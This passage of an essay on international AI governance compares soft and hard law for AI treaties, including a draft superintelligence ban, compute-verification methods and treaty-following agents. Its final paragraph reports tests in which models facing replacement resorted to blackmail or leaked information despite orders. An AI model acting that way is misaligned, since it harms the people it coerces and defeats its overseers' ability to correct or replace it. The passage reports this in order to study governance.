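The supporters could negotiate a binding treaty elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines, which the United States and Russia never joined. Supporters therefore face a choice like the one that shaped Wassenaar, between a stricter agreement and one that includes the most powerful states.

### The United States, China and the United Nations

Abbott and Snidal expect strong states to resist delegation most. American officials have opposed it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China has been more welcoming to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. But such an organization needs no authority over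 its members, so we cannot infer from the proposal whether China would accept outside judgment of its own laboratories.

In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Such oversight could involve quite different degrees of delegation. A panel of scientists that publishes its findings would rate at most a d and would restrict governments little. An inspectorate that could order a laboratory to stop a training run would rate a D, and the American objection would fully apply to it.

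Who signed what is a poor test of this prediction. Stanciuc reports that neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The Paris Call gives no outside body authority over any state, so fear of delegation does not explain well why they stayed out. China has not signed the Convention either, but it had no chance to. Only the EU, Council of Europe member states and countries that helped negotiate the text can sign, and others must wait for an invitation after it enters into force.

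The United States signed the Convention in September 2024 under President Biden, then opposed binding rules in Geneva two years later under President Trump. American power changed little in between. The change of government probably explains the shift better than the country's strength does, and Abbott and Snidal's prediction about strong states does not cover such changes.

### Companies as signatories

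Abbott and Snidal say that firms and activists, as well as states, seek legal arrangements to solve their problems. They expect private groups generally to want hard law that serves their own interests. But these groups often disagree with each other and with governments, and softer law then offers a compromise.

The Paris Call looks like such a compromise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the ten companies that first signed it, and the Canadian list also included four research and advocacy groups. The companies got a statement that legal frameworks should give them "legal certainty for their economic development", and governments got promises about testing and shutdown, with many qualifications. Even so, Google and Meta did not sign.

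Companies cannot become parties to a treaty like the Convention, so they can sign only softer texts, and their signatures are not evidence that they prefer soft law. Soft law does allow the organizations that build the models to make promises directly, whereas a treaty binds governments, which must then pass laws to reach companies. Through the Paris Call, France and its partners got commitments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft without the agreement of the US government. But the companies can abandon those commitments without legal penalty, and their American competitors need not make them.

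### Other reasons to stay soft

Sovereignty costs are only one possible reason these agreements are soft. A government may also prefer a vague declaration because it fears that binding limits would make it lose a race with a rival, or because it doubts that the risks are large enough to need them.

These three reasons for avoiding strict commitments should lead governments to different choices when the offer changes. A government that fears losing a race might accept strict limits if it could verify that its rivals kept them too. One that doubts the risk would see little point in strict limits even if they could be verified. A government that mainly wants to protect its sovereignty might accept precise promises but reject the inspectors. None of the three agreements included such an offer. The EU governments' refusal to have the Commission discuss national security is the best evidence for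 concern about sovereignty, because a discussion in the Conference would hardly slow a country's AI development. The American position in Geneva is more ambiguous, and Russia's stated reason, that existing law is enough, concerns the need for new rules rather than sovereignty.

The cases in the table are also not fully independent. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to the G7 and signed both the Convention and the Paris Call, so the same governments helped choose the form of all three. They may have kept all three soft for the same reason, or for a different reason each time.

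## Whether advanced AI calls for a hard treaty or a soft start

Abbott and Snidal's theory supports opposite conclusions about advanced AI. It favors hard law because every country could gain from a shared limit on dangerous development, and a country that secretly broke the limit might gain a lot too. But AI also matters to national security and changes quickly, and nobody knows where it will lead, so the theory gives reasons for soft law as well.

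### The two arguments

The argument for hard law has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do enormous harm, so countries would gain a great deal by limiting it together.
2. Each government would be tempted to break the limit while the others kept to it.
3. A violation would be hard to detect and could harm everyone.
4. Binding and precise rules, with outside inspectors, would prevent violations that a looser agreement would not.

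The most disputed point is how much harm to expect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They think a 10% chance is more than enough to justify a treaty, but most respondents put the chance lower.

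It is not obvious that governments would be tempted to cheat on an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues call the race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory. If every government shared that view, a limit would need no more enforcement than a technical standard does. Hard law is useful because some governments might think they could control what they built, or suspect that a rival thinks so. The argument for a hard treaty therefore assumes that governments would be worried enough to sign but still confident enough to cheat.

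The case for a hard treaty also assumes that hard law would work. In the earlier numerical example, greater harm made a hard rule more worthwhile only because the rule prevented some violations. Preventing violations depends on detecting them, which is harder when chips are kept in smaller groups. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center with 10,000 leading AI chips, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

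The argument for a soft start also has four premises:

1. Because AI matters to national security, outside control over it has a very high sovereignty cost.
2. AI changes faster than governments can amend a treaty.
3. Governments cannot yet predict how binding rules would affect them.
4. If they start with soft rules, they can harden them in time.

Few people dispute the point about security, and AI is indeed changing quickly. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling threefold each year, so a limit left unchanged for two years would allow systems that once needed nine times as much computation. But a treaty can let a technical body adjust its limits, as their draft does. This makes the treaty more flexible, but it also delegates more authority and so raises the sovereignty cost.

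Uncertainty can favor either a hard treaty or a soft start. An ambiguity-averse government could fear the worst effects of staying out of a treaty as much as those of signing it. Scher and colleagues recommend a low limit on computation because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous system.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether soft rules would harden in time. If they wouldn't, the case for a soft start is in effect a case for relying on soft rules alone.

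### An informal organization first

Erdélyi and Goldsmith's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020) applies Abbott and Snidal directly to AI. They first proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018, but in the 2020 version they accept that an existing body might serve instead. They compare harder and softer forms on six trade-offs.

| Trade-off | Reason for a harder form | Reason for a softer form |
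|---|---|---|
| Binding or flexible commitments | Violations will be hard to detect | AI is too new for governments to agree on binding terms |
| Delegation or autonomy | Shifts in power will tempt states to cheat | Weapons and data mining affect national security |
| Shared or guarded information | Checking compliance with a later treaty will require disclosure | States rarely share powerful technology |
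| Low running costs or a quick start | Standard procedures save effort over time | AI could do harm while negotiators argue |
| Large or small administration | Binding rules will later need oversight and enforcement | Members must first decide what the body is for |
| Routine or uncertain problems | Established systems handle recurring problems well | AI is unpredictable and its problems are new |

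Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommend starting with an informal body that has little administration and issues nonbinding recommendations, guidelines and standards. A neutral country would host it, and experts from government, industry and universities would take part. Governments could decide later whether to make it more formal.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith favour a soft start partly for political reasons. On delegation, they find it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a body with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI better, but they reject it for now because governments would not agree to it. Soft law is therefore partly a second best for them, whereas Abbott and Snidal often defend it as the better choice on its merits. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also wanted to involve governments before each developed its own policies, which would be hard to reverse.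 That reason has weakened since 2020, because the EU and others have passed their own AI laws.

### Three paths from soft to hard

Abbott and Snidal describe three ways cooperation can deepen. Governments can sign a framework convention and add detail later, as they did for the ozone layer. A small group can adopt demanding rules and then admit more members, as the European Community did after starting with six. Or governments can begin with a nonbinding text and later put its content into a treaty, as they did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, much of which became binding when two covenants came into force in 1976.

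A small group of countries may struggle to attract new members if outsiders had no say in its rules. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, mention the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. Several countries outside Europe joined it, but Brazil declined until 2022 and India was still declining in 2024, partly because neither had taken part in the negotiations.

Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention on AI, open to all countries. Its conference of the parties would later negotiate protocols to supply the details. They fear that otherwise the United States and its allies will write one treaty, on the safety of AI models, and China will lead poorer countries in writing another that stresses sharing AI's benefits. A convention with vague duties on both subjects might keep everyone in one system. It would also let governments postpone detailed rules until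 they understood the technology better.

Framework conventions have a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol came into force about four months after the ozone convention it belongs to, but the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement took 22. Villalobos and Maas cite the international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states settle for a framework because they are deadlocked, and the same deadlock then slows the protocols. Eleven years would be a very long time in AI, because if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 over that period.

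A framework convention can also do harm before its protocols are agreed. Some governments may treat its minimum duties as sufficient, or ratify the convention and refuse the protocols. Villalobos and Maas add that a weak convention could create the illusion that the world had regulated AI.

They recommend a hybrid to avoid this. The convention would have detailed duties and immediate verification wherever states already agree, and vague duties elsewhere. It would list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make market access depend on meeting international standards.

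States may agree on very few details. Villalobos and Maas cite, as evidence of common ground, UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a growing view that certain kinds of AI should be banned. Such general agreement doesn't show that governments would accept the same ban, let alone the same inspectors, so the hard-law part of a hybrid convention might be very small.

### When powerful states disagree

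The three paths work best when governments want roughly the same thing and need time to reach it. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft and hard law reinforce each other where powerful states agree. Where those states disagree about who should bear the burdens, each promotes rules in whichever forum suits it and often uses new soft law to undermine existing hard law.

Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. The United States wanted open markets and relied on WTO law, bringing a case against the EU in 2003. The EU wanted more room for precaution and sought it in other forums, including the Codex Alimentarius, a UN body that writes voluntary food standards. WTO rules treat Codex standards as a benchmark, so a voluntary standard could help decide a trade case. Shaffer and Pollack argue that such links make soft law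 lose its advantages, because negotiators stop sharing information and start bargaining. Hard law also becomes less certain, because judges have to take account of competing rules.

The rivalry between the United States and China over AI is a serious problem for a soft start. Each could sponsor voluntary standards that favored its own companies and then cite them against stricter rules. The hybrid convention might make this worse. If market access depended on AI standards, governments would fight over them as they fought over Codex.

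Shaffer and Pollack's argument does not favor a hard treaty either, since governments with opposed interests would probably not sign one. But it suggests that soft rules will harden over time only if the powerful states also come to want similar things.

### A draft ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues are on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Their November 2025 paper includes the full text of a possible treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model.

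| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ in further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the ban would still be strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit.

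To enforce the limits, countries would have to move every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities within 120 days. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or reduces the computing power needed to train it, because better methods would let developers do more within the same limits.

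For most countries, the draft is {O,P,D}. It is binding, it sets precise numerical limits, and it delegates power to a technical body that can order a pause in training or change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also need both votes to order a surprise inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. For these two, the draft delegates less and is closer to {O,P,d}, similar to the US–Soviet arms treaties.

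That fits Abbott and Snidal's expectation that strong states resist delegation, but the draft would still restrict the two powers a lot. An American company would need approval from Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run, and a Chinese company from American ones. CoCom's members accepted a similar veto, but from allies. Other countries would have even less control, and the weak ones would get little of the protection they usually seek from hard law. The council could amend the treaty without their consent, and parties could sabotage or bomb facilities in a country that was developing superintelligence.

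Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would have drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, some useful AI capabilities would be lost, and verification could expose sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends, although they think the present course is more dangerous in this respect. They add that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

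The draft may already need to be stricter. It lets people keep using existing models, partly because it was not clear in August 2025 that these could contribute much to building superintelligence. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once models can do this, governments must also control how people use them, and that this would require more invasive measures.

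### A treaty that allows development on conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposed a less drastic treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold if they submitted to audits of the model, their information security and their safety management. A network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

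This treaty would be precise about which models it covered but vague about what counts as an unacceptable risk, so {O,p,D} seems a fair code for the treaty as written. In practice, the delegation might be weaker. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. Countries would expose fewer secrets, but the United States would have to trust a Chinese auditor's report on a Chinese model.

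The conditional treaty would let the United States keep its lead, and governments would give up less than under a ban but rely much more on the audits. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. If auditors can't recognize a dangerous model, their power to pause it would offer little protection.

Even the compute threshold would be hard to negotiate. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements that set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

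### Lowering the sovereignty cost

Entering a hard treaty in stages can make it easier to accept. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path in which the United States and China first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Later they exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. They bring the full treaty into force only after testing verification methods. Both this very hard proposal and Erdélyi and Goldsmith's soft one could therefore start soft and become hard over time. The two teams disagree mainly about how much time there is. During the early stages, chips would spread and governments could build secret facilities. Some governments might also be content with an early stage and stop there.

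A right to leave also limits what a state gives up. The draft copies the "supreme interests" exit clause of older arms treaties, with 12 months' notice. But the departing state must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries may still attack its facilities if it then pursues superintelligence. With these conditions, the clause hardly lowers the sovereignty cost. An easier exit would lower it more, but a country could then prepare inside the treaty and leave to race ahead.

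Less intrusive verification looks more promising. Inspectors can learn something about what chips are doing from their power use, heat and network traffic, without reading the data. Slow connections between chips can make large-scale training impractical while still letting people run existing models. The draft also allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centers, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably choose one of those. Controls inside the chips could eventually replace many inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to need two to five more years of development, plus time for installation.

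AI might also help enforce AI treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that obey their government unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. Governments could then accept strict rules with fewer inspections, because their agents would refuse to break those rules. This would suit a ban on attacking another country's power grid. It would help less with a limit on AI training, unless laboratories could no longer train models without such agents.

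Making agents reliable enough is the main difficulty. The same paper reports tests in which leading models facing replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked information, often despite direct orders not to. Attackers could also hijack an agent. A government could keep a second set of agents that ignored the treaty, so its rivals would still want to inspect the systems in its ministries and armed forces. It may guard those systems even more closely than its data centers.
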